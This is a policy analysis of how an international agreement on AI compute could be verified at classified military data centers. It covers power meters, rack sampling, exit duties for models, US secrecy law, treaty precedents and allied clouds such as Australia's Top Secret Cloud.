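If the host government runs the verifier and holds its keys, the inspectors have no independent reason to believe most of the items on their list. The verifier's message then amounts to a diplomatic promise. It may still have some value, because sending false messages would require several people to lie every month, and one of them might reveal the deception.

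Two additions would make it more useful. The full record would stay in the region, but each message could include a hash of it, so that the host could not rewrite the record undetected before a later investigation. The inspectors could also compare the messages with readings from a power meter for the hall. To cheat, a host would then have to falsify the record and disguise the power use so that the two agreed.

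### The security officer's objection

The officer responsible for a classified region would object that any added device is a possible way in. A network tap could copy secrets, a sensor could hide a transmitter, and a verifier that exchanges messages with every chip could shut them all down at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that, without strong precautions, someone could design taps and sensors with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

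They suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published design, possibly one developed jointly. The host could supervise manufacturing, scan every device and take apart a random sample. It could also keep the devices off any outside network and physically limit how much data they send. Cankaya and colleagues' optical splitter adds a check during operation by letting the host read everything that goes to the inspectors.

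These precautions help, but the officer could fairly object that they work best for simple devices. Technicians can take a current probe apart and account for every component. But a verifier contains a modern processor and a lot of software, and nobody can show by inspection that it has no hidden weakness. The inspectors, in turn, worry that the host will tamper with a device while supposedly examining it. Both sides would therefore want seals that show tampering and a random choice of which devices go into service and which ones technicians take apart.

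The objection is strongest against network taps inside the cluster, which handle the secrets themselves, and weakest against a slow power meter on the supply line outside the hall, which has no data connection to the computers and cannot send them commands. The officer would still object that a sudden rise in the meter's readings might reveal a military operation in advance. The host could reduce that risk by keeping the readings in a sealed recorder and releasing them a month later, but this would also delay the inspectors' discovery of a forbidden training run by a month.

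## Detecting commercial training moved into classified facilities

A power meter or a verifier might show that someone is training a large model inside a classified hall, but not whom the model is for. A company or a government could therefore place a large training run in an exempt facility to avoid the rules on commercial training. The run could use the same chips, code and data as one in a commercial data center and differ only in being labeled exempt.

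What a developer gains by moving a training run into a classified facility depends on the rule. California's law applies to the developer wherever the chips are, so the move would hide a violation but not make it legal. If an agreement exempted whole sites, moving the run to one would both hide it and make it permissible.

### Military, mixed-purpose and relabelled training

| Case | Example | Who gets the results |
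|---|---|---|
| Real military training | An agency fine-tunes a model on intercepted messages | Military and intelligence users only |
| Mixed-purpose training | A company trains a model to read satellite images for the Pentagon, then builds the improvements into a commercial product | Both military and commercial customers |
| Relabelled commercial training | A company trains its next public model in a classified hall and calls it a defense project | Commercial customers |

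The exemption is for real military training, although a cap may limit the amount. Commercial training relabelled as military is plainly a violation. Mixed-purpose training is harder to judge because everyone may be honest when it starts. For example, an agency might order a model for its analysts, and a year later the company might ask to sell it to insurers. That model would stay exempt forever if the exemption depended only on its original purpose, whereas a rule based on where the model goes would apply as soon as the company took it out of the classified facility.

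Companies already work on government computers. Reflection, which develops open models, will supply the Energy Department with models that the department can customize with its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection will also use the department's computers for research in the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science. This arrangement isn't evidence of diversion, and the work need not be classified. But a developer that spends a year on such projects will probably learn things that improve its other models, even if it removes no files.

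### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the report's main passages. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they didn't learn from them. Training would build information from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments into the model itself. Earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

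An unnamed defense official said the Pentagon would still own the data, and that company staff with the right clearances might see it in rare cases. The Pentagon planned to test the models with unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Two people familiar with such operations said training would happen in a data center accredited for classified projects, where a copy of a model would be paired with the data. They may have been describing normal practice rather than a decision about where to train.

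It is unclear who would own the trained model, which matters more for diversion than who owns the data. The accounts also differ on who would do the training. According to MIT Technology Review, the companies would, while Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the Pentagon training copies of their models. Both could be right, since an engineer can start a training job without reading the documents in it.

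The plan is almost certainly to fine-tune models, not train them from scratch, because it starts with a copy of a finished model. This could take little computing. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model from the background section on 10 million reports of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about four hours. Pretraining the same model took 1,500 times as much. But heavy reinforcement learning would need far more computing than this example, and the official gave no limit.

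It is also unclear whether any training on classified data has begun. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies are for deploying AI. According to The Intercept, the blacked-out section on mission models in OpenAI's contract is titled "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement". "Refinement" might mean fine-tuning a model on classified data or only improving its instructions.

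In September, Vincent described government-tuned models that had recently come online, but these run on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI will not train its models on data from that platform, where its version is called ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI's own promise, which also doesn't cover classified networks, is slightly narrower. It rules out training "public or commercial models", which leaves room for a model that only the military uses.

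If the plan goes ahead, relabelled training will be harder to spot. Any training in a classified region is suspicious while the region only runs finished models, but once companies train there legitimately, inspectors would have to tell the relabelled jobs from the legitimate ones. The developers' software and some of their cleared staff would also already be there.

Developers' reports would not cover all of this training, because agencies can fine-tune open models themselves. Palantir is bringing NVIDIA's open models to US agencies, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

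### Incentives and obstacles

There appears to be no publicly known case of a company moving commercial training into a classified facility to avoid monitoring. This is weak evidence that nobody would do it, because no agreement on AI computing is in force, so there has been little to evade, and outsiders would have had trouble detecting a case.

A company would gain most from moving commercial training into a classified facility if monitoring were slow or exposed its methods. If an agreement required approval before each large run, a developer that skipped it could release its model months before its competitors. The secrecy around a classified site would also keep rivals from learning about the run. Some cloud companies will both serve developers who might want to hide a run and operate classified sites where they could hide it. CoreWeave will be one of them if its plan for classified data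 centers succeeds. Its commercial business depends on a handful of very large customers, according to Constantin.

For a company acting alone, though, the obstacles are probably decisive:

- Only cleared US citizens may operate the equipment. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and clearing the others takes time.
- Accredited space is scarce, and the government would notice if its analysts had to wait because a commercial run was using the chips.
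- Uncleared experts can't log in to fix a problem. Cleared staff would have to describe each fault in a message that passed a security review.
- Commercial customers are outside the air gap, so the company would need the government's permission to bring the model out.

Moving the training data in is a smaller problem. At four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model would fill about 60 terabytes, which a link carrying one billion bits per second could deliver in less than six days if reviewers didn't delay the transfer. Faults could cause a longer delay. If 20 faults each needed outside help, and each exchange took three days, they would add 60 days to the 65-day run. Vincent reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters the leading AI company changes "every month". A developer would accept a two-month delay from training in a classified facility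 only if it expected regulation to cause a very long delay elsewhere.

These obstacles do much less to stop a government, because it grants the clearances, accredits the buildings and approves what leaves them. A government that wanted its national champion to get ahead of a rival country could clear a team of 50, give it a new hall and approve the model's release when it was ready. Officials might not regard this as cheating, since they could sincerely believe that a leading commercial model serves national security. So negotiators should worry mainly about companies and governments acting together.

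### What a monitor could look for

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Thousands of chips move into a classified hall and return a few months later | The military needed extra capacity during a crisis |
| A classified hall's power use rises for weeks while a commercial hall of the same company uses less | Military users have started running AI agents day and night |
| Specialists in pretraining get clearances and start working at a classified site | The company is fine-tuning a model for the Pentagon |
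| A company releases a model whose declared training does not account for its abilities | The company has found better methods |

The chips' return is stronger evidence of commercial training than their arrival, because military demand for AI can rise for many reasons, but it would be odd for it to fall just as the company released a new commercial model. Staff movements are easiest to interpret when inspectors know people's jobs. Engineers who help officers use a model have an obvious reason to be at a classified site, while experts in pretraining do not. A government could declare how many of the developers' staff work in each specialty without naming them.

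The size of individual jobs might also help reveal commercial training. Engadget reported a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI, that one model trained on secrets and used across the whole department could reveal them to people without the right clearance. In April, Fortune (2026) described a small group of companies that help agencies use AI without this kind of exposure. One of their founders put the market at about $2 billion. Agencies that take this risk seriously will probably train separate versions for separate groups of users. Real military training would then consist mostly of many small jobs, so a single job lasting months would stand out.

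Chip transfers, power use and staff movements are together good evidence that a facility is training something big, but poor evidence that the model is commercial, because a large, genuine military project would cause all three. Suppose one exempt facility in 100 hides a commercial run, and that any given sign appears at 80 percent of the facilities with a hidden run and 10 percent of the others. One sign raises the chance of a hidden run from 1 percent to about 7 percent. If the signs were independent, two would raise it to 39 percent and three to 84 percent. Because they have a common cause in large military projects, the actual increase from seeing two or three is smaller.

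The released model is the only link between the classified facility and a commercial product. Inspectors would compare its test scores with those of models whose training they had monitored. If models with similar scores took 10^26 FLOP to train and the developer declared 10^25, inspectors would ask where the other 90% of the compute came from.

The explanation may be innocent. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer's two-year lead over the others could explain a ninefold gap. A smaller gap would prove almost nothing. The weights don't settle the matter either, because inspectors can count the parameters in a finished model but not the tokens it was trained on. A 100-billion-parameter model is the same size whether it was trained on 15 trillion tokens or 150 trillion. An unexplained ability therefore gives inspectors a reason to ask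 for training records, but it isn't enough to support an accusation.

### Remedies

Four remedies could make diversion harder. They fail in different situations.

| Remedy | The company sells the model | The model stays inside | The government helps to hide the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty when a model leaves | Catches it at the exit | Misses it | Fails if the government's own reviewers let it out |
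| Signed record of training origin | Catches it at the point of sale | Misses it | Can still work, because the check takes place outside |
| Cap on exempt capacity | Limits the size of the run | Limits the size of the run | Works only if inspectors can count the chips |
| Protected whistleblowing | Works if enough staff know | Works if enough staff know | Much weaker |

### A duty when a model leaves

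An exit duty would treat a model as monitored from the moment it left the classified facility. It could work like this:

1. When a model enters the facility, staff record a hash of its weights.
2. When someone asks to take a model out, the security reviewer computes the hash again. If it matches one on the list, nobody has changed the model, and it may leave without further questions.
3. If there is no match, the owner reports which model it came from and how much computing the facility used to train it.
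4. That computing counts toward the commercial limits as if the owner had used it in an ordinary data center.
5. The owner completes any tests that the commercial rules require before selling the model.

This rule would need few new procedures, since the government already reviews everything that leaves a classified facility. A company couldn't pass off a retrained model as the original, because the hashes would differ. Nobody would have to judge what the training was for. An agency could train a model for its own use without reporting the training under this rule, and the company would have to account for it only if it wanted to benefit commercially.

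The agreement would have to define a "model" broadly enough to include the changes made by fine-tuning, because a company that has the original outside could export only those changes. Some methods of fine-tuning store them in a file about 1 percent of the model's size, or 2 gigabytes in this example. A limit on the volume of outgoing data would therefore work better against pretraining than against fine-tuning. At 1 gigabyte a month, exporting the 200-gigabyte model would take almost 17 years, or about four years if the company compressed it to a quarter of its size. Exporting the changes would take two months. Intelligence agencies also send images and video to less secret networks, so a limit this low would need exceptions, and anyone cheating would try to use them.

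S. 4656, a Senate bill on companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, counts theft or exfiltration of a model's weights as a "covered incident", according to the text on GovInfo. That provision would not help much with diversion, because a company that relabelled commercial training as classified work would probably take the model out with official approval. An exit duty therefore has to cover authorized departures as well.

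Detection also depends on whoever reviews what leaves the facility. If the government took part in the deception, its reviewer could record the model as ordinary software. The agreement could at least attach consequences to refusing to answer questions. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a state won't cooperate, as nuclear inspectors can, or making the refusal itself a breach of procedure.

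### A record of where the model came from

With a signed record of training origin, inspectors could question a model's seller without entering the classified facility or asking the military anything. Anyone selling a large model would have to show which monitored data centers had trained it, when, and with how much computing. A model trained in a classified hall would have no such record unless it had gone through the exit duty.

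A false training record would have to match the data center's own accounts of how its chips were used. If a company claimed that 4,000 H100s in Ohio had trained its model for 65 days, but those chips had been serving banks at the time, the accounts would contradict the claim. Any training record would also have to start from the model's random initial weights. Otherwise the company could do most of the training in the classified hall, bring out the partly trained model as a "starting point" and record only the last few days.

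A careful cheat could still run a small training job in Ohio and claim that it produced the better model, which was actually trained in the classified hall. Re-running parts of the declared job might expose this, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a test as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the record will deter careless cheating more than determined cheating. It will also be less useful for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it and pass it on without the original developer's knowledge.

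### A model that never leaves

Both of these remedies fail if the model stays where it is, because a company could still benefit from it in ways that no weight check would reveal. For example, the hidden model could generate training data for a smaller commercial one. Ten million worked solutions to math and programming problems, at 1,000 tokens each, would fill about 40 gigabytes, a fifth of the space that the 100-billion-parameter model takes up. The commercial model might then learn from them with relatively little computing. Its origin record would accurately list every operation in its own training but omit the hidden model's training, which mattered most.

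The agreement could require companies to declare large sets of model-written text when they leave a classified facility, and reviewers could check samples. Research findings would be much harder to control. If the hidden model produced a better training method, an engineer could write it down on two pages or remember it.

Of the four remedies, only a cap on exempt chips limits such a model directly, because the cap applies regardless of what the model is for or where it goes. But the cap has to leave enough chips for legitimate users. The 100,000 analysts with AI agents in the earlier example needed about 12,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight months if the analysts did without them. The cap therefore works best if the parties can also check, at least roughly, that the chips are being used for inference rather than training.

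Whistleblowers can reveal a model that never leaves the classified facility, because people have to build it. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping reports narrow in scope and out of public view. If each person who knew about the training run independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64 percent for a team of 50 and 18 percent for a team of 10.

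Secrecy makes it harder for staff to expose violations in two ways. A technician who replaces a broken server may not know whether the job on it is military, so fewer people could recognize a violation than work on site. Those who do recognize one can lawfully tell only someone with the right clearance, who will usually work for the same government. Telling that person may be enough to catch a company that has deceived the government. But an engineer who discovered that the government had ordered the deception would need a protected way to reach the other parties to the agreement, and few governments would want to provide one for a classified site.

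If the agreement is meant to keep competition among commercial developers fair, a model that never leaves the classified facility and contributes nothing to a product does little harm, and negotiators could rely mainly on exit duties and origin records. If the agreement is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerously capable model, even a model that never leaves matters, and negotiators would need a tight cap and some way to check what happens inside the facility.

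## Giving inspectors access under secrecy law

Enforcing a cap on exempt chips eventually requires someone to enter the classified hall, as do most ways of checking how the chips are used. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, though they acknowledge in the introduction that verification could leak sensitive information. US law does not flatly forbid such access, but it divides control over secrets among several agencies, the president and Congress, so an inspector with one official's permission may still need permission from several others.

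### Entering a room without learning a secret

US secrecy rules control information more than buildings. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), which sets the rules for companies that hold government secrets, defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". An inspector who walks past covered racks and blank screens and cannot learn anything classified from them has arguably not had access. Managed access, in which the host hides its secrets but still answers the inspectors' question, depends on this distinction between entering a site and being able to learn its secrets.

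People without clearances already enter these facilities, though they are very different visitors from a Chinese inspector. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) lets uncleared technicians install and maintain unclassified equipment if cleared Americans with technical knowledge watch them the whole time. It also sets conditions for officers of close allies who work inside American facilities.

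Covers are not enough if the number of chips in the hall is itself classified, because the inspectors come to confirm that number. The government would then have to declassify it or formally release it to the other parties before the visit.

### Who can lift each rule

| Rule | What it blocks | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification order | Access without a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know | The agency that produced the secret can agree to its release; the president can order the release or change the rule |
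| Industrial security rules | Disclosure to foreigners by a company | The agency that controls the information; the Pentagon can amend the rules if four other agencies agree |
| Limits on foreign ownership and influence | A clearance for a company under foreign control | The agency that oversees the company's clearance |
| Intelligence-facility standards | Compartmented information outside approved rooms | The head of the intelligence agency concerned can waive the standards; the Director of National Intelligence can change them |
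| National disclosure policy | Release of classified military information to other governments | An interagency committee can make exceptions; the president can change the policy |
| Atomic Energy Act | Release of nuclear weapons data | The president and the Energy Department within limits; otherwise Congress |

Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, sets the three conditions in the table's first row. Need-to-know means that a person requires the information for an authorized government task, so even a fully cleared American cannot look around a classified hall without such a task. The order makes exceptions for emergencies, historians and former senior officials, but none of them covers an inspector. A more useful clause allows release to a foreign government if the president directs it or the originating agency consents, and it counts international organizations as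 foreign governments.

Special access programs, which protect exceptionally sensitive information, are harder to open to inspectors. Within the government's own secrecy watchdog, an agency can limit access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. Foreign inspectors would be asking for access that agencies can deny to some American overseers.

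Under the industrial security rules, a provider needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. It needs separate approval to store that information on its premises. Only an organization formed under US law and located in the United States can get a facility clearance, so a foreign inspection agency would have to enter as a visitor. The rules do not limit a US government agency's power to grant access to anyone it designates, but they stop a provider such as Amazon from granting access by itself.

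Three details of the rules would cause trouble:

- A foreigner's request for a classified visit goes through an embassy to the US government, which is hard to combine with a surprise inspection.
- Even after the government approves a visit, the company may decline it.
- The company must not tell foreign visitors how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has set. Under managed access, inspectors have to know what the host is withholding.

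A limited authorization for foreign employees and consultants would not help, because it covers rare skills that a government contract urgently needs and excludes Top Secret and intelligence information. Foreigners can make long-term visits if a government agreement makes those visits essential, which might allow the continuing access that Scher and colleagues want.

**Foreign influence.** The government can suspend a company's clearance if a foreign interest has the power to direct its operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. Inspectors who only count racks don't have that power, but an international body that could order Amazon to switch off chips might. To avoid the problem, the agreement should require any shutdown order to go to the US government, which would then instruct Amazon.

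*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010) sets out ICD 705, the standard for intelligence facilities that Microsoft and Oracle build to. It allows the head of an intelligence agency to waive the construction and security requirements for a documented mission need. A waiver would let inspectors' equipment into the building, but it would not entitle inspectors to the classified information there.

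These standards also help inspection. The Director of National Intelligence keeps an inventory of all such facilities, including their locations, accreditation dates and waivers. The government could use it to prepare a declaration of exempt sites. The technical specifications call for telecommunications cables to enter through a single opening where possible, and for each cable to be labeled with its use. Inspectors looking for an undeclared cable could start at that opening.

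The office tightened the standards in 2025, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025). The changes require more radio shielding and measures such as power-line filters, and many existing facilities may need complete rebuilding. Contractors have four to five years to comply. Accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, so including a power meter and an inspection corridor in the rebuilt halls would be much easier than adding them later. The filters would probably block the fast signals that a current probe outside the wall could otherwise pick up, but a slow meter should still work.

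US national disclosure policy sets the criteria and limits for releasing classified military information to foreign governments and international organizations, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency. One criterion is that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and US officials are unlikely to believe that of China. The interagency committee that runs the policy can approve exceptions, and the National Security Council receives a yearly report on them, according to a handbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.11* (1992) also requires approved information to pass from government to government, so a provider could not give a classified chip count directly to inspectors.

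Nuclear weapons data is classified as Restricted Data under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The act lets the United States share some of this information with other governments, but only for listed purposes and under formal agreements that Congress can review. The Energy Department controls access, and the industrial security rules explicitly preserve that authority. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon could admit an inspector to Restricted Data in the National Nuclear Security Administration's cloud with Amazon by waiving its own rules.

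In 1994 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the exchange of some weapons data with Russia, to help confirm that each side was dismantling warheads. The two governments never concluded the agreement they needed for the exchange. An AI agreement could avoid the need for another amendment if inspectors saw only chips and racks. If the design of the cluster revealed something about weapons work, Congress would probably have to change the law again.

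It is less clear how far Congress can restrict a president who wants to let inspectors in. In a 2004 signing statement, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022), President George W. Bush argued that the Constitution gives the president control over national security secrets, and that the president needs no permission from Congress to exercise it. He relied on the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), but that case concerned a worker's clearance, and the opinion left room for Congress to legislate. Bush's signing statement also gives only his own view of the law.

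A president could therefore probably admit inspectors to most classified regions by executive order, but the next president could revoke the order just as quickly. A lasting agreement would need legislation for that reason, and also because the providers have their own rights.

### The provider's position

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own or lease many of the buildings inspectors would want to enter. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches protect businesses too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. They could get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Random audits of data centers could probably meet that test.

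An inspection based on suspicion might be harder to arrange. The US government can consent to a search of its own buildings, but not of the commercial hall next door. If China suspected a hidden training run because of an intercepted message, it might not want to show the message to an American judge.

Providers also owe their customers confidentiality. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to the US government without legal process, and commercial contracts often add further protections. An inspector can count racks without seeing any files, but would need a different legal basis to read job records.

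Trade secrets are a more immediate worry. The way a company arranges and cools its servers may be valuable to a competitor, even if none of it is classified. Amazon would object to a Chinese inspector who might describe its data hall to Huawei, which sells AI chips and cloud services. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if an inspection destroys their value.

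The company's staff may be unable to help inspectors. The industrial security rules let a company confirm that it has a government contract if that fact is not classified, but the company needs the government's approval before publishing many other unclassified details. A technician who tells an inspector which agency uses a row of servers might be committing a crime. An agreement should therefore name one government official to answer inspectors' questions, so that nobody takes a technician's silence as evidence of cheating.

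### What earlier treaties allowed inspectors to see

The missile inspectors had the longest stay and the least access to the inside of the plants they watched. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other country for 13 years. The Americans watched the Votkinsk plant, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, while the Soviets watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

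Inspectors could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and at Votkinsk the Americans had an X-ray machine to examine their contents. They could also have a limited number of missile canisters opened each year, but they could not enter the production buildings. The procedure nearly broke down in March 1990, when Soviet officials let several missiles leave without an X-ray during an argument over how to use the machine. The two governments then agreed on the procedures, and monitoring continued until 2001.

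AI hardware would be harder to catch at the gate of a classified region than missiles were at Votkinsk. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van, so inspectors would have to check far more vehicles.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to the substances the treaty covers. It can also ask inspectors to choose at random a set number of rooms to inspect, or admit only one inspector to a particularly sensitive area. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

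The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention considerably weakens inspectors' right of access. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a power the convention does not give. The law generally forbids the government to require contractors to waive their constitutional rights as a condition of a contract, so officials could not avoid the warrant requirement by writing consent into every contract. Companies can sue the United States over certain harms that inspectors cause, including the loss of trade secrets.

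Belfield mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention's "rigorous inspections" as a model for AI. The description fits the convention's routine inspections. Inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites, and they watched the United States destroy its declared chemical weapons until it finished in 2023. But no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so managed access under the convention remains largely untested at secret military sites where a rival alleges cheating.

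Nuclear inspectors have even less access to American military work. The US Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 2009, expanded the information and access the agency could request at civilian nuclear sites. The protocol excludes any activity with direct national security significance, along with the places and information connected to it. The United States alone decides what qualifies. It may also use managed access at the places it opens to inspectors.

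If an AI agreement copied this clause, the United States could exclude an entire Top Secret cloud region from inspection. The older exemption for naval nuclear fuel at least requires states without nuclear weapons to report how much material they have exempted. An AI agreement could combine that reporting duty with INF-style checks at the gate and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for inspections inside. The president's power to refuse inspections would still be a serious weakness, but Congress might insist on it, as it did for chemical weapons.

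### A visit to a building with two halls

Suppose a provider's building has a commercial hall with 1,200 racks and a classified hall with 300. Each rack holds four servers with eight H100s each, so the government has declared 9,600 exempt chips in the classified hall. The inspectors want to confirm that number and make sure the building has no third hall. They are not trying to find out what the chips compute.

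The inspectors give 24 hours' notice, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that disputes which area to inspect can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which would be enough time to remove many servers.

Even 24 hours' notice would give eight crews, each removing one server an hour, time to take out 192 servers, or 1,536 chips. The agreement should therefore require exit cameras to start recording as soon as notice arrives, and the host should hold any crate large enough for a server. Nothing can stop the host from ending a forbidden job and deleting its records during those hours, so the visit can verify hardware but is a poor way to catch illicit training.

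The inspectors measure the outside of the building and compare their measurements with a floor plan. If the lengths of the two halls, offices and cooling rooms add up to ten meters less than the building's length, they ask what is in the gap. They then visit the commercial hall, where staff have covered customers' names.

Before the inspectors enter the classified hall, its staff switch off the screens, remove papers and cover all labels. Temporary numbers from 1 to 300 identify the racks. Cleared escorts lead the inspectors along a marked path, and partitions hide analysts' and administrators' desks.

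The host must not know in advance which racks will be inspected, and the inspectors must not be able to steer the choice toward a rack that interests their intelligence service. Each side writes a number from 1 to 300 and seals it in an envelope. They open both envelopes and add the numbers, subtracting 300 if the total is over 300. The result is the number of the first rack. They repeat this until they have 20 different racks.

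An escort opens each rack so the inspectors can count the servers. The host then switches off one server, removes its storage drives and pulls it out. The inspectors count its chips and compare their serial numbers with the ledger, recording only whether they match.

Suppose the host has secretly put eight servers instead of four into 30 of the 300 racks. The extra servers would hold 960 H100s, enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run in about ten months. A sample of 20 racks has an 89 percent chance of including at least one overfilled rack. Detecting a smaller violation would require a larger sample, which would mean switching off more servers and disrupting more military work.

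**Instruments.** The security officer's main concern is anything that could record or transmit.

| Instrument | Rule for the classified hall |
|---|---|
| Tape measure, flashlight, paper and pencil | Allowed |
| Numbered seals | Allowed after the host has examined a random sample |
| Camera | The host supplies it and takes the pictures; both sides review them |
| Phones, watches and radios | Banned |
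| Fast current probe | Banned, because its readings could expose details of a model |
| Slow power meter | Stays outside the hall |

The camera rule resembles practice under the INF Treaty, where the host's escorts took photographs at the inspectors' request. The US specifications for intelligence facilities restrict cameras but allow them for official purposes if the facility's written procedures permit it. The procedures must therefore already cover inspections when the inspectors arrive.

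A host might refuse to open two of the 20 sampled racks, saying they belong to a special access program. The claim may be true, but if a host could refuse any two racks without consequences, a cheating host would refuse overfilled ones. Inspectors would then catch it only if the sample contained at least three overfilled racks, and their chance of success would fall from 89 percent to 32 percent.

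A host that limits access to a rack should have to offer inspectors something in return. It could cover everything except the edges of the servers so that the inspectors could count them, or admit one inspector instead of the whole team. If none of this works, the rack counts as unresolved and the dispute goes to a joint commission, as under the INF Treaty. The inspectors should not be able to force the rack open, because few governments would sign an agreement that allowed it.

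The inspectors write their final report on paper before leaving. It gives the number of racks they chose, how many they saw, how many matched the declaration and how many the host refused to show. Security officers can remove government secrets and trade secrets, but not the number of refusals or the inspectors' conclusion. Both sides sign the report, and the US government sends it to the other parties. A result such as "18 racks matched, two unresolved" is less satisfying than a verdict, but other governments can compare results over several visits to judge whether the refusals form a pattern.

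### Who should do the inspecting

Foreign inspectors would have the strongest reason to look for cheating, and their own government would be most likely to believe them. The United States would object that China would send intelligence officers. Even with every rack covered, a trained observer could learn something from the cooling, the locks and the number of guards. The United States could reject individual inspectors, but it would struggle to identify all the intelligence officers among them.

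International inspectors might reduce this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams. Still, an inspector from a third country might pass information to a government or a company, and the inspection agency might have few people who understand AI data centers well enough to recognize a deception. Beijing would also have to accept the inspectors' conclusion without sending its own people into the hall.

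Using cleared Americans as inspectors would require the fewest legal changes. The industrial security rules already let US government inspectors visit a contractor's site when they present their credentials, and require the company to cooperate with official security reviews, including private interviews with employees. Inspectors would still need legal authority to conduct treaty visits and access to the relevant compartments. China would object that the US government was paying the people inspecting it. American officials would not trust a cleared Chinese inspector's report on a military data center in China either.

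The best arrangement is probably to divide the work so that no foreigner needs to see the classified hall. Foreign or international inspectors would watch the exits, measure the building and help choose which racks to examine. Cleared Americans would enter the hall, remove the drives from the servers in those racks and wheel the servers into an empty room next door for the inspectors to examine.

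This weakens the check, because the inspectors outside could not be sure that each server came from the chosen rack. The Americans could bring out a server from a normal rack and leave the overfilled one closed. Seals from an earlier visit would help identify the racks, but someone would have had to watch them being installed. A screened window or a one-way camera that showed only the numbered racks would help more, if the security officer accepted it. Otherwise, at least one outsider would have to go in.

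## Assigning responsibility for allied clouds run by US companies

The inspectors in the two-hall example needed permission only from Washington. If the classified hall were in Australia and an American company ran it for Australian spies, the inspectors would also need Australia's consent, and it would be less clear which government should have declared the chips. The chips would be counted twice if both governments declared them, and left out if each government relied on the other to do it.

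### The main allied clouds

Australia's Top Secret Cloud is the best documented of these clouds. In July 2024 the government announced that Amazon would build it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It will cost at least A$2 billion over ten years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services*. The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024) lists ten intelligence agencies as users. The armed forces will also use it. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2024), Defence Minister Richard Marles said the cloud would be in place from 2027, at purpose-built sites in Australia whose locations would stay secret.

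In the press, Greene (2024) reported in *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence* that the project would have three data centers, run by a local Amazon subsidiary. Giannini, in *Top secret 'cloud' service to bolster Australian spies*, gave mid-2027 as the target. A year after the announcement, experts doubted that the project would meet that date and that Australia had enough cleared staff, according to Brookes in *Australia’s Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty*. Public sources do not make clear whether the project was on schedule in late 2026.

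Britain has published almost nothing about its intelligence agencies' contract with Amazon. The Financial Times revealed it in 2021, and Data Center Dynamics cited estimates of £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. The Ministry of Defence has been more open about its £400 million contract with Google, which will help it share secret information with the United States. The UK Government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says Google will recruit a team in Britain to manage the technology.

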